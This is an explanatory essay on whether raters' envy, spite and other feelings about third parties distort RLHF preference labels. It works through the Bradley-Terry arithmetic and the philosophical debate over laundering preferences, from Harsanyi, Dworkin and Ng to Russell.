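# Removing envy and other feelings about other people from human preference data

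## How feelings about other people enter preference labels

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them first on very large amounts of text and then on human judgements. In the second stage, a person called a rater reads two of the system's answers to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Some raters are paid workers with written instructions, and others are ordinary users who are shown two answers side by side. Developers then adjust the system so that it writes more answers like the ones raters picked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

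Outputs often concern people, and raters' feelings about those people may affect labels that developers treat as judgements on the two outputs. A preference about what happens to someone else is called an other-regarding preference. It can be kind, such as wishing someone well, or hostile, such as envy or spite. The question is whether hostile preferences get into the labels, and whether developers should remove them.

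Suppose a man tells an assistant that a colleague got the promotion he wanted. The assistant drafts two replies. One helps him make his own case by suggesting that he list last year's results and ask his manager what would have changed the decision. The other mocks the colleague and suggests that their main qualification is laughing at the director's jokes. The rater picks the mockery. The colleague is a third party, someone who appears in the output but is neither its user nor its rater, and has no say in the label.

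### From one choice to a training objective

The label holds very little: a request, two replies and which of them won. To train on it, developers need a number for each reply, and most of them get one from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. It assumes that every reply y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

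P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

A reward model is a neural network trained to produce these scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the training, which minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the labels. Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, most strongly when the model had scored the loser higher. If seven raters in ten pick the mockery, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The labels determine only this difference, because adding the same constant to both scores changes no probability. A rater who disliked both replies therefore leaves the same record as one who liked both.

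In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on these methods, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste among the things that go into that single score, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface she used. Some interfaces let the rater record how strongly she prefers one reply (early work on Claude used an eight-point scale), but almost everyone reduces this to a chosen and a rejected reply before training.

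In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for drifting away from the starting model. In Rawat's closed-form solution, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the reply's score. In the promotion case, training to that optimum would multiply the odds of mockery against help by (7/3)^(1/λ). If the starting model wrote the helpful reply twenty times as often as the mocking one, λ = 0.5 would raise the odds by a factor of 5.4, and mockery would appear about one time in five. With λ = 0.1, the factor would be nearly 4,800, and mockery would appear almost every time. Real training stops short of the optimum and learns from many requests at once, so these figures only illustrate how the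 assistant can come to give a reply almost every time when only a moderate majority of raters preferred it.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model. It rewrites the reward as λ times the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and starting probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when developers subtract one reply's reward from the other's, so they can train the assistant directly on the labels. The method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, and whatever moved the rater still influences the assistant.

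More labels dilute the effects of raters' stray feelings when those effects are independent of one another and centred on a stable judgement. Effects that persistently push judgements the same way remain in the average however many labels there are, and the reward model learns them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about stress rather than envy, and offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no results yet. Amusement at the expense of people who get promoted could plausibly push many raters the same way, though this is conjecture, because most people who work have at some time lost out to somebody.

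### Envy and its neighbours

Everyday speech runs several of these feelings together, and the case for removing them depends on which one is in play.

| Term | Meaning | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Wanting another person to do well, for that person's sake | A nurse covers a sick colleague's shift and tells nobody |
| Envy | Unhappiness at another person's being better off than oneself | A man liked his car until his neighbour bought a better one, and would feel relief if she had to sell it |
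| Pride | Pleasure in one's own standing or achievement | A runner enjoys her medal, and enjoys it less on hearing that every finisher got one |
| Spite | Wanting, for its own sake, another's preferences to be frustrated | A driver about to leave stays in the parking space because someone is waiting for it |
| Sadism | Pleasure in another's suffering, often in causing it | A manager scolds a nervous trainee in public because he likes to watch her squirm |
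| Schadenfreude | Pleasure at another person's misfortune | A student is pleased to hear that the best in the class has failed a driving test |
| Inequity aversion | Dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one is behind or ahead | A waiter minds when a colleague takes most of the tips, and minds when he does so himself |
| Resentment | Anger at a perceived wrong or injustice | An employee is angry that her manager promoted his nephew over better-qualified staff |

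Pride matters here only when it depends on someone else being lower, as the runner's pride partly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* points out that longing painfully for a convertible is not the same as envying the neighbour who owns one, even if you first saw it in her driveway. On one account, the envier minds the difference between himself and his rival, which would explain why his pain tends to go away when the rival loses the thing, even though he gains nothing. Other philosophers recognise a benign envy that wishes the rival no loss. Their opponents reply that such a state is either not envy or not benign, and they describe a "decent envier" who would not push a button to deprive the rival, even in secret. This person may still be readier than others to laugh at a story that shows the rival in a bad light. The promotion case is very similar. A rater gives up nothing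 by picking a joke and harms nobody she will meet, so envy could affect the labels of people who would never act on it.

Most philosophers hold that resentment differs from envy because it includes a moral complaint. If the director promoted a flatterer over better staff, anger at the promotion is resentment and may well be justified. But envious people tend to find a moral complaint too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this complaint may be a rationalisation of their hostility. A rater's sincere report that the promotion was unfair therefore doesn't establish whether she felt resentment or envy.

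Economists distinguish these feelings by payoffs instead of reasons. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the experimental literature, Fehr and Charness (2024) give a two-person formula in which a person's satisfaction is (1 − w) times his own payoff plus w times the other's. The weight w equals α when he is behind and β when he is not. An altruist has positive weights, a spiteful person has negative ones, and someone averse to inequity has a negative α and a positive β. Suppose the man and his colleague both earn 50, and the promotion raises the colleague's pay to 60. With α = −0.3, the man's satisfaction falls from 50 to 47 although his own pay has not changed. If he had won the promotion himself, a β of +0.3 would give him 57, less than the 60 he earns, because he also dislikes being ahead. A β of −0.3 would give him 63, because he enjoys it when his colleague is behind.

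The envious man and the inequity-averse man look alike as long as the colleague is ahead. Some people mind only being behind. Collins, in *Distribution*, says that inequality-averse people dislike having less than others and *may* also dislike having more. The formula cannot distinguish inequity aversion from envy in people who mind only being behind. It also has no term for whether the colleague deserved the job. Fehr and Charness treat merit, luck and kindness separately.

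### Four readings of one label

The rater may have picked the mockery because of a feeling of her own. If she is a paid worker, she has never met the colleague, so any hostility she feels is on the user's behalf, perhaps because she once lost a job to someone similar. If the rater is the user, as when ChatGPT shows its users two answers and asks them to choose, he may envy the colleague himself.

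She may also have felt no hostility and was guessing at what a disappointed man wants to hear. "Helpful" is vague enough to allow that. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater looking for emotional support could in good faith choose the mockery as a show of loyalty, while one looking for actionable advice could just as sincerely choose the plan.

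She may have found the mocking reply funnier, in which case she would also have chosen an equally sharp joke about the office printer. Finally, she may have read the man's message as a report of favouritism and thought the mockery was deserved. In that case, one added sentence about the colleague's better sales figures would have changed her choice.

These variations would help distinguish the readings, but the dataset contains only the original pair. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets that outsiders can analyse typically record the request, the replies and the choice, often the time, and only sometimes who the rater was. They usually include no direct measure of the rater's state. Standard quality checks are designed to catch other problems. The mockery label might involve none of the common labelling errors listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026): a liking for long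 answers, trust in fluent wrong ones, conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and drift in labels over time.

Consistency checks do not solve the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues separate genuine preferences from answers given without any real opinion, preferences made up on the spot, and artefacts of the measuring procedure. They treat stability over time and across wordings as signs that a preference is genuine. By these criteria, a rater who reliably enjoys seeing successful people mocked has a genuine preference, but it remains open whether that preference deserves any weight.

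How to treat the mockery label depends largely on what the developers asked the rater to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs she might have. She might be extending the developers' own judgement to cases they have no time for. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to their own preferences. In that case, the label is an error if the developers would have chosen the other reply, and they can overrule it without asking about her motives. She might instead be providing evidence, either about some fact or about what her community thinks. Envy distorts evidence about facts, but if the developers want to know what the community likes, the community's envy is part of the answer. Or she might have some authority to decide, as one member of a representative group. Discarding her label because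 of her motive then seems rather like disqualifying a voter.

Coyne finds that many instructions, perhaps most, leave it unclear which job raters have. The InstructGPT instructions required raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not specify by whose standard. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne expects labels gathered under unclear instructions to be a mixture. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values.

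### Which preference a label records

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of preference, which helps separate what a rater picks from what anyone has reason to want. A welfare preference concerns only the person's own welfare. An all-things-considered preference concerns overall goodness, including social and moral considerations. An elicited preference is whatever a particular training procedure draws out of people. In the paper's example, a survey asks users whether they would enjoy an assistant that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Following the combined answers may serve the users' immediate welfare, but the answers are a poor guide to what users would favour once they had considered the law and the effect on writers.

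A preference label records an elicited preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in RLHF this is usually a judgement of goodness of a kind, such as how well a reply follows its instructions. It may match neither the labeller's welfare nor what the labeller prefers all things considered. The man chose the reply that mocks the colleague, though the reply that helps his career is probably better for his welfare. He may also prefer the helpful reply all things considered, unless he thinks the colleague has earned some ridicule.

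Welfare preferences exclude envy by definition, but they also exclude altruism and any thought that mocking an absent colleague is unkind. Working back to them from elicited preferences would therefore remove more than envy. All-things-considered preferences keep the kindness, but they may also keep the envy, since a person who has considered everything can still be envious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather train assistants to a standard for good assistance that respects third parties and that the people affected have agreed on. A label favoring a mocking reply is then wrong if the reply falls short of the standard, whatever the rater felt. Developers would not have to work out raters' motives, but somebody would still have to decide whether a mild joke about a colleague falls short.

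Whether such preferences *should* count is a moral question, and people answer it before seeing any data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has proposed giving envy little weight. Whether anyone can identify these preferences in a dataset is an empirical question, and the four readings of the mockery label suggest that it may be hard. How much is lost by removing them depends on what else is removed with them and how much the assistant changes as a result, including whether it becomes any less likely to learn spite itself. A person may believe that envy deserves no weight and still oppose a filter that deletes every label like the mockery one, because some of the raters behind those labels were objecting to favouritism.

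## Philosophical arguments for ignoring preferences about other people

Philosophers and economists were debating hostile preferences long before reward models existed, because utilitarianism faces the same problem. In its preference-based version, the best policy is the one that produces the most total preference satisfaction. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, begins with two cases where this standard seems to go wrong. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing of its presence upsets them. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority may increase total satisfaction. Amartya Sen compared a government that taxes a rich man to help a poor one with a government that lets one man torture another for pleasure. He set the numbers so that each man is equally satisfied under both governments, which means that anyone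 who considers only satisfaction must rank the two equally.

One remedy is to leave some preferences out before adding up the rest. Goodin calls this laundering preferences in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). Writers who favour it disagree about which preferences to leave out and why, and some of their reasons for excluding envy apply equally to kindness.

### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

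The economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", a paper reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He starts from "preference autonomy", the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. He allows one correction, because the preferences people show in their behaviour may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He therefore counts only their "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose.

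This correction would remove some envy, since someone who is furious about another person's promotion this morning may care much less next week. But a person can be calm, well informed and still malicious. Harsanyi therefore adds a separate exclusion for "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even where these are someone's true preferences. He argues that, in utilitarian theory, all our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, and only his hostile preferences are excluded.

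A utilitarian can dispute this. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the contrary view, held that no pleasure is bad in itself. According to Smart, sadists repel us because in our world they invariably do harm, and total utility already includes that harm. Someone with goodwill towards both the sadist and his victim could give the pleasure some weight and the pain much more. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim, which he did hold, that the pleasure has no weight. In a passage that Goodin quotes, he denies that sympathy could require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a very large number of them would get a very high utility from it. Many people will agree, but the passage restates his premise more than it supports it.

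Harsanyi also lists preferences to exclude without giving a general test for identifying them. He mentions that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion, and leaves the problem for another occasion. The list includes resentment, which is debatable because John Rawls and others treat resentment as a moral complaint. The argument from goodwill also applies only partly to envy. A man who envies his colleague's job would feel relieved if the colleague lost it or if he got an equally good job himself. Goodwill gives others a good reason to help him get such a job, but no reason to make the colleague lose his.

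### Dworkin and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the line differently, between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. In his example, a white applicant may favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's main argument, which Chang quotes, is that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats each person's wishes on a par with everyone else's, but once external preferences count, a person's chances also depend on how much other people respect or like him and his way of life. Dworkin called this "a form of double counting".

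Suppose a hospital has one treatment, worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Ben. Ann should get it. Now suppose three neighbours dislike Ann and would each gain 1 if she went without. If their preferences count, treating Ben has the higher total, 11 to 10, although Ann needs the treatment more and the neighbours don't need it. The totals are the same if we replace the neighbours with three friends of Ben who would each gain 1 from his recovery. If counting the neighbours' preferences wrongs Ann by changing who gets the treatment, counting the friends' preferences seems to wrong her too. Dworkin accepts this and leaves out altruistic preferences along with contemptuous ones.

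Some algebra shows why the cases match. Let wⱼ be person j's own welfare, and let aᵢⱼ be the weight that person i's preferences give to it. Then i's satisfaction is uᵢ = wᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼwⱼ, with the sum running over everyone else, and the total across all people is

Σ uᵢ = Σ (1 + the sum of everyone else's weights on j) × wⱼ

Each person's welfare thus counts once, plus however much other people care about it. If three friends each put a weight of 1/8 on Ben's welfare, his multiplier rises to 1.375 and his welfare of 8 counts as 11, which is more than Ann's 10. If three neighbours instead each put a weight of −1/10 on Ann's welfare, her multiplier falls to 0.7 and her 10 counts as 7, which is less than Ben's 8. Concern for others can change the result only if it is unequal, because equal concern would give everyone the same multiplier and leave Ann ahead.

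H. L. A. Hart didn't think anyone was counted twice, and suggested that leaving out external preferences is "undercounting", which denies equal respect to the people who hold them. Each version of the hospital case has five people, and a utilitarian consults each of them once. The friends' three points belong to the friends, and Ben's multiplier rises above 1 only if we credit their satisfaction to him. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since it seems accurate only to someone who has already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later replied that he had meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it. Similarly, a note in *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), an article on the final form of the argument, claims that a utilitarian who values the preference of a woman called Sarah twice is morally inconsistent, whatever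 this does to the sum.

The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* reports that critics also doubt that anyone can clearly separate personal preferences from preferences about other people. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If satisfaction at a neighbour's misfortune is a good, a wish for her misfortune is a personal preference. Envy is particularly hard to classify. A man who wants to be the best-paid person on his team has a preference about his own position, but a cut in his colleagues' pay would satisfy it as well as a rise in his own.

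### Ng on concern without feeling

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts the charge of double counting, but only for some preferences. In Ng (1999), *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, one person cares only about his own welfare, while a second person's preferences equal her own welfare plus half of his. Policy x gives them welfare of 2 and 7, and policy y gives them 6 and 2. Adding up welfare favors x by 9 to 8, but adding up preferences favors y by 11 to 10, because the first person's welfare counts one and a half times. Counting the second person's concern for him therefore leads society to choose y, even though she prefers x by 8 to 5.

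Ng would leave out this sort of concern, but he would keep what he calls the minding effect, in which one person's fortunes actually make another happier or sadder. He imagines drawing lots between two people, one of whom must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope the second survives, because the relatives' grief is a further harm and including it does not count any harm twice. He criticises Dworkin, and Harsanyi's later work, for excluding both kinds of concern.

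Some economists told Ng that people always prefer what makes them happiest, because anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must be happier for it. He answers with a story about a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first brings you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second brings you 999 trillion and gives everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so you won't feel guilty. Ng expects most people to press the second button out of concern for others, even though it would make them less happy than the first.

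Under Ng's distinction, Ben should win if his recovery would make the friends happier, because their three points are then real benefits to three further people. If they merely favour him, Ann should win. The result is more uncomfortable for the neighbours, since the distinction excludes those who simply want Ann to go without but still counts those who would enjoy her illness. Ng doesn't discuss gloating neighbours, but he holds that feelings about an event "should certainly count", and his distinction makes no exception for schadenfreude.

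### Excluding malice but not kindness

Adding a second dose of the treatment to the example distinguishes the neighbours from the friends, which none of the arguments about counting does. Ben's friends don't object to Ann recovering too, but the neighbours do, and with enough neighbours the total is higher if the second dose goes unused. With eleven neighbours, treating both patients scores 18, while treating Ben alone scores 8 + 11 = 19. No number of friends could have this effect, because they gain the same from Ben's recovery whether or not Ann is treated.

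The further premise must therefore concern the content of preferences. It holds that a wish for someone to be worse off, for its own sake, gives nobody a reason to make her worse off. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill is one way to defend this moral judgement, which does not follow from any rule about fair counting. A drawback of excluding only such wishes is that friends' preferences still count, so Ann loses the only dose to a man with more friends. Harsanyi eventually gave up this narrow exclusion. Chang reports that by 1988 he had endorsed Dworkin's proposal to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

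| What goes into the total | Three hostile neighbours | Three friends of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Every preference | Ben, 11 to 10 | Ben, 11 to 10 |
| All but antisocial preferences (Harsanyi's earlier view) | Ann, 10 to 8 | Ben, 11 to 10 |
| Personal preferences only (Dworkin, and Harsanyi later) | Ann, 10 to 8 | Ann, 10 to 8 |
| Each person's happiness (Ng) | Ben if they would enjoy Ann's loss, otherwise Ann | Ben if his recovery would make them happier, otherwise Ann |

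Ng would ignore concern for other people provided that the total already takes full account of their welfare. The total in the hospital case includes both Ann and Ben, but preference labels in the promotion case leave out the colleague, because no label records how the mockery affects the person it mocks. A rater who rejects the mocking reply out of consideration for the colleague is not counting the colleague twice. Without that rater's label, the colleague may not count at all. The double-counting argument therefore gives developers no reason to discard such considerate labels, though Harsanyi's argument against hostile labels still applies.

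### Goodin on laundering

Societies often deal with hostile preferences by giving the people they target rights. A constitution can forbid segregation no matter how many voters want it. Goodin calls this an output filter, because it blocks certain results after all preferences have entered the calculation. He prefers input filters, which keep some preferences out of the calculation. A state that weighs its citizens' wish to humiliate a minority disrespects that minority, even if it then declines to act on the wish. He adds in a note that the two filters are not equivalent, because people's hostility can still affect how they choose among the options an output filter leaves.

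In training, a developer could either remove the labels that reflect envy or keep every label and forbid the assistant to mock third parties. With the second approach, envy might still influence the assistant, because a rater who envies a colleague might prefer the less warm of two polite replies about that colleague. Removing labels would also address this problem, if anyone could identify the right ones.

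Goodin wants to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences as far as possible, rather than imposing an outside ideal on them. Sometimes a person's choice doesn't reflect what she wants, perhaps because she lacked information. Sometimes she has a preference she would rather not have, such as envy she is ashamed of, and ignoring it respects her wishes. People may also agree to give up their preferences about one another if everyone else does. For example, an office worker who enjoys jokes about the most recently promoted colleague might gladly give them up in exchange for not being the subject next year.

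Goodin also argues that even a sadist implicitly wants public policy to respect people's dignity. He reasons that a sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog only because people have a dignity that dogs lack, so the sadist's pleasure depends on society recognising that dignity. This seems to prove too little, because the sadist may need other people to respect his victim without wanting them to protect her from him. The argument is also hard to extend to envy. A man who envies a colleague's promotion needs the promotion to be worth having, but he doesn't need anyone to respect the colleague.

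Goodin's final ground restates Harsanyi's point about sympathy as a claim about the logic of adding up preferences in the first place. He concedes that these internal grounds may not go far enough and that we may have to fall back on outside ideals. For example, mutual forbearance gives a majority no reason to spare a permanent minority whose forbearance it will never need. In that case, he relies on moral principles that people have made their own.

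Goodin also thinks that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers did not vote on public works as they had said they would, because community values became more important to them during the discussion. Elections may have a similar effect even without discussion. One vote almost never decides the result, so a voter gives up almost nothing by voting on principle. A single preference label almost never decides anything either, and a paid rater's role and written instructions might encourage her to put her own feelings aside. An ordinary user who clicks on the funnier reply has no such role and no audience. Goodin's evidence comes from voters and villagers, so it doesn't establish whether raters launder their labels.

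### Hare's case for counting everything

R. M. Hare, a leading utilitarian, refused to exclude hostile desires at all. According to Chang, Hare concedes that utilitarianism would require satisfying a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews if that desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved. But Hare argues that no actual Nazi had desires that strong, so critics who invent such cases are testing the theory against unrealistic examples. Our moral intuitions are suited to ordinary life, he argues, and may mislead us about cases that never arise. In real cases, Hare thinks it is better to push institutions towards ending harmful pleasures and hope that the people who enjoy them will change.

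Chang replies that nobody's desires need to be fantastically strong, because adding more Nazis and reducing the number of victims would eventually make the total favor genocide. The possibility that hostile people might change doesn't help either, since genocide would be wrong even if we knew that they never would. Chang also gives realistic cases, such as a government deciding on an immigration limit. If the other arguments were evenly balanced, counting the satisfaction of xenophobic voters could settle the matter.

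The point about numbers is also an objection to merely discounting hostile preferences, as Chang observes in a note. It applies to Stuart Russell's suggestion that envy should get little weight, if "little" means more than zero. At full weight, three hostile neighbours are enough to take the treatment from Ann, and at a tenth of full weight, twenty-one are enough. Similarly, if developers gave hostile labels a tenth of the usual weight, the hostile side would still win any comparison in which more than about 91% of the labels were hostile. Such comparisons may be rare enough for a developer to accept, but discounting can't satisfy a philosopher looking for a principle against persecution.

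Hare's defence also requires the total to include the victims' suffering, which he thinks outweighs hostile desires. Preference data includes the raters who enjoy the mockery but leaves out the colleague they are laughing at. The usual label doesn't record how strongly anyone feels, either, so mild amusement counts as much as a serious objection. Someone who accepts Hare's theory could therefore still favour removing hostile labels, as a crude way to correct for the victims' absence. Hare's advice to discourage harmful pleasures is another reason to remove these labels, since an assistant that learns to supply mockery does not discourage people from enjoying it.

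### Moral and political preferences

Many external preferences express a belief about what is right, and Dworkin had a separate argument for leaving these out. A Nazi, for example, wants Jews' preferences to count for less because they are Jews. This preference expresses a theory of how to weigh people that conflicts with utilitarianism, so a utilitarian must consider that theory false. Dworkin says a utilitarian who counts the preference anyway contradicts himself.

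Chang doubts this, because one can think a view false, try to argue people out of it, and still count their wish to see it carried out. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* adds in a note that if the Nazi's theory of justice won by such a count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim that the theory is true. Dworkin's reasoning would also exclude every other preference based on a non-utilitarian theory, including Rawls's egalitarian one.

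Chang nevertheless thinks that counting such preferences turns the utilitarian into a kind of political pollster, who asks what people believe is right when he should be working out what is right. The utilitarian may even sacrifice people's own interests to a doctrine he rejects, merely because it is popular. Chang therefore excludes external preferences too, because they are incompatible with equal concern for everyone. He excludes tribal loyalty to one's own group as well as contempt for another, since partiality conflicts with equal concern just as hatred does.

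Chang does not go as far as Dworkin, who would also ignore personal preferences that stem from moral beliefs, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner would then have reason to talk environmentalists out of recycling, since the planner would ignore the satisfaction they get from it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagine an opera singer who performs mainly because she enjoys pleasing an audience, and note that on Dworkin's theory she should not be permitted to sing. Chang would count all these preferences, but not preferences about how *other* people should live. For example, he would count a wish not to come across pornography, even if its source is moral, but not a wish that nobody else should read it.

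On this view, a user's preference that his own assistant not sneer at people on his behalf counts, but the preference of a rater who sincerely thinks the colleague deserves ridicule for getting the job through favouritism does not. Chang can ignore her preference because his theory accounts for fairness elsewhere, in the rules for trading one person's welfare against another's. Training on labels doesn't account for fairness separately unless developers add a way to do so, for example in the instructions they give to raters. If they don't, removing moral preferences from the labels removes the complaint about favouritism altogether.

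### Gabriel on aligning AI with preferences

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applied several of these concerns to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He considers whether an AI system should follow instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He raises three problems for revealed preferences, which are the preferences people show in their behaviour. First, people want things that harm themselves. Second, they have preferences about other people's conduct, such as their sexuality or private behaviour, and a system that counted these automatically could restrict those people's freedom or happiness. Some of these preferences are malicious, such as wanting to harm others or "see them fail in painful ways". Third, people with few opportunities learn to want less than they deserve.

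Better information would not fix malicious preferences. Gabriel appeals to David Hume's view that a fully informed person who reasons perfectly about how to achieve their goals can still have any goal, including harming others. Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences separately for the same reason, since correcting people's mistakes doesn't remove their malice. Gabriel thinks it is better to align a system with people's interests, because a system that respects everyone's interests is less likely to hurt anyone. But this leaves open whose interests count and how to weigh them against one another.

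Gabriel ultimately favours principles drawn from people's moral beliefs. These could leave users free to direct a system within limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel thinks this would prevent alignment with malicious goals "in many cases", but it might not in all, because a community's moral beliefs include beliefs about how other people should behave, and some communities condemn private conduct that harms nobody. A system aligned with those beliefs would bring back, as moral values, some of the preferences that Gabriel had objected to. Chang's complaint about the political pollster would then apply to the system's developers. Gabriel's answer is to look for a fair way to choose principles among people who disagree, rather than for the one true moral theory. He considers finding that fair method the central problem.

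## Why choices alone cannot separate envy from weak concern

In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on designing machines that learn what people want, Stuart Russell suggests giving envy little weight. He imagines a robot that serves two people, Alice and Bob, by maximising the sum of their utilities. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's. If the factor is positive, she is nice. If it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she is happier when Bob is worse off, even if she gains nothing. Russell reports that Harsanyi excluded malice, and thinks designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" in the same way.

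Russell adds that this kind of hostility comes less from malice than from envy and pride in being ahead. Mathematically, both work much like sadism, since a fall in Bob's well-being eases Alice's envy or increases her pride. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

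Russell therefore considers giving pride and envy little or no weight too. But he notes that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. They are also hard to separate from caring, because an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him may act just like an Alice who cares only a little and has no envy. Russell makes this point only briefly, and some algebra shows how widely it applies.

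### Two Alices

Suppose Alice and Bob are colleagues and Bob is ahead. Let w_A and w_B be their well-being, C the caring factor, and E the strength of Alice's envy, which makes her mind the gap between them. Leaving out the pride term in Russell's own formula, her utility is

U = w_A + C·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) = (1 + E)·w_A + (C − E)·w_B

Envy lowers the weight Alice puts on Bob's well-being. It also raises the weight she puts on her own, because anything she gains narrows the gap between them. An envious Alice with C = 0.5 and E = 0.25 has utility 1.25w_A + 0.25w_B. A lukewarm Alice with C = 0.2 and no envy has utility w_A + 0.2w_B. The envious Alice's utility is 1.25 times the lukewarm Alice's, so they rank every option in the same order as long as Bob stays ahead. If well-being is measured in hours of free time, each would give up one hour for Bob only if it saved him more than five.

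Suppose an assistant acts for Alice with instructions to ignore her envy, and Bob asks for an hour of her time that would save him three. Without her envy, the envious Alice gives Bob's well-being a weight of 0.5, so his three hours are worth 1.5 of her own and the assistant should agree. The lukewarm Alice gives it a weight of 0.2, so his three hours are worth 0.6 of her own and the assistant should refuse. Either Alice would refuse if she decided for herself, and because their choices are the same, the assistant can't tell from those choices which Alice it is working for.

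Other combinations of envy and caring fit Alice's choices as well as these two do. Her choices reveal only k, the weight she puts on Bob relative to the weight she puts on herself. For any level of envy E, a level of caring C = k + (1 + k)·E gives the same k.

| Caring (C) | Envy (E) | Hours Bob must save before she gives up one | The same once envy is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
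| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 1 |

The Alice in the bottom row cares about Bob as much as she does about herself. Openly hostile choices narrow the possibilities a little. If Alice would give up something just to make Bob worse off, C − E must be negative, so she has some envy or malice. We still can't tell how much, because strong envy may be outweighing real affection.

### Noise in the choices

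The envious Alice's utilities are 1.25 times as large, and under the Bradley-Terry model, larger differences in utility produce more consistent choices. Agreeing to Bob's request would lower the envious Alice's utility by 0.5 and the lukewarm Alice's by 0.4, so they would agree about 38% and 40% of the time, respectively.

That calculation assumes that both women choose with the same care. A more general version of the model divides the difference in utility by a noise level τ, often called the temperature:

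P(A preferred to B) = σ((U(A) − U(B)) / τ)

Doubling the noise τ has the same effect as halving every difference. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. If the envious Alice's τ is 1.25 and the lukewarm Alice's is 1, the two agree to Bob's request equally often, and the same holds for every other choice while Bob is ahead. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where a careful player with little at stake looks like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

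Researchers often fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, requires the weights in a person's reward to add up to one, and sufficiently varied comparisons then determine both the weights and the noise. Under that rule, both Alices have weights of 5/6 on themselves and 1/6 on Bob. The rule doesn't affect predictions of their choices, but it discards the part of the difference between them that matters for removing envy.

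Choices that involve payments of known size don't separate envy from noise either. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses such choices to estimate each person's noise, assuming that a unit of money adds one unit to anyone's utility. But while Bob is ahead, a pound adds more than one unit to the envious Alice's utility, because it also narrows the gap between them. Her choices would therefore give an estimate of (1 + E)/τ, which combines envy and noise.

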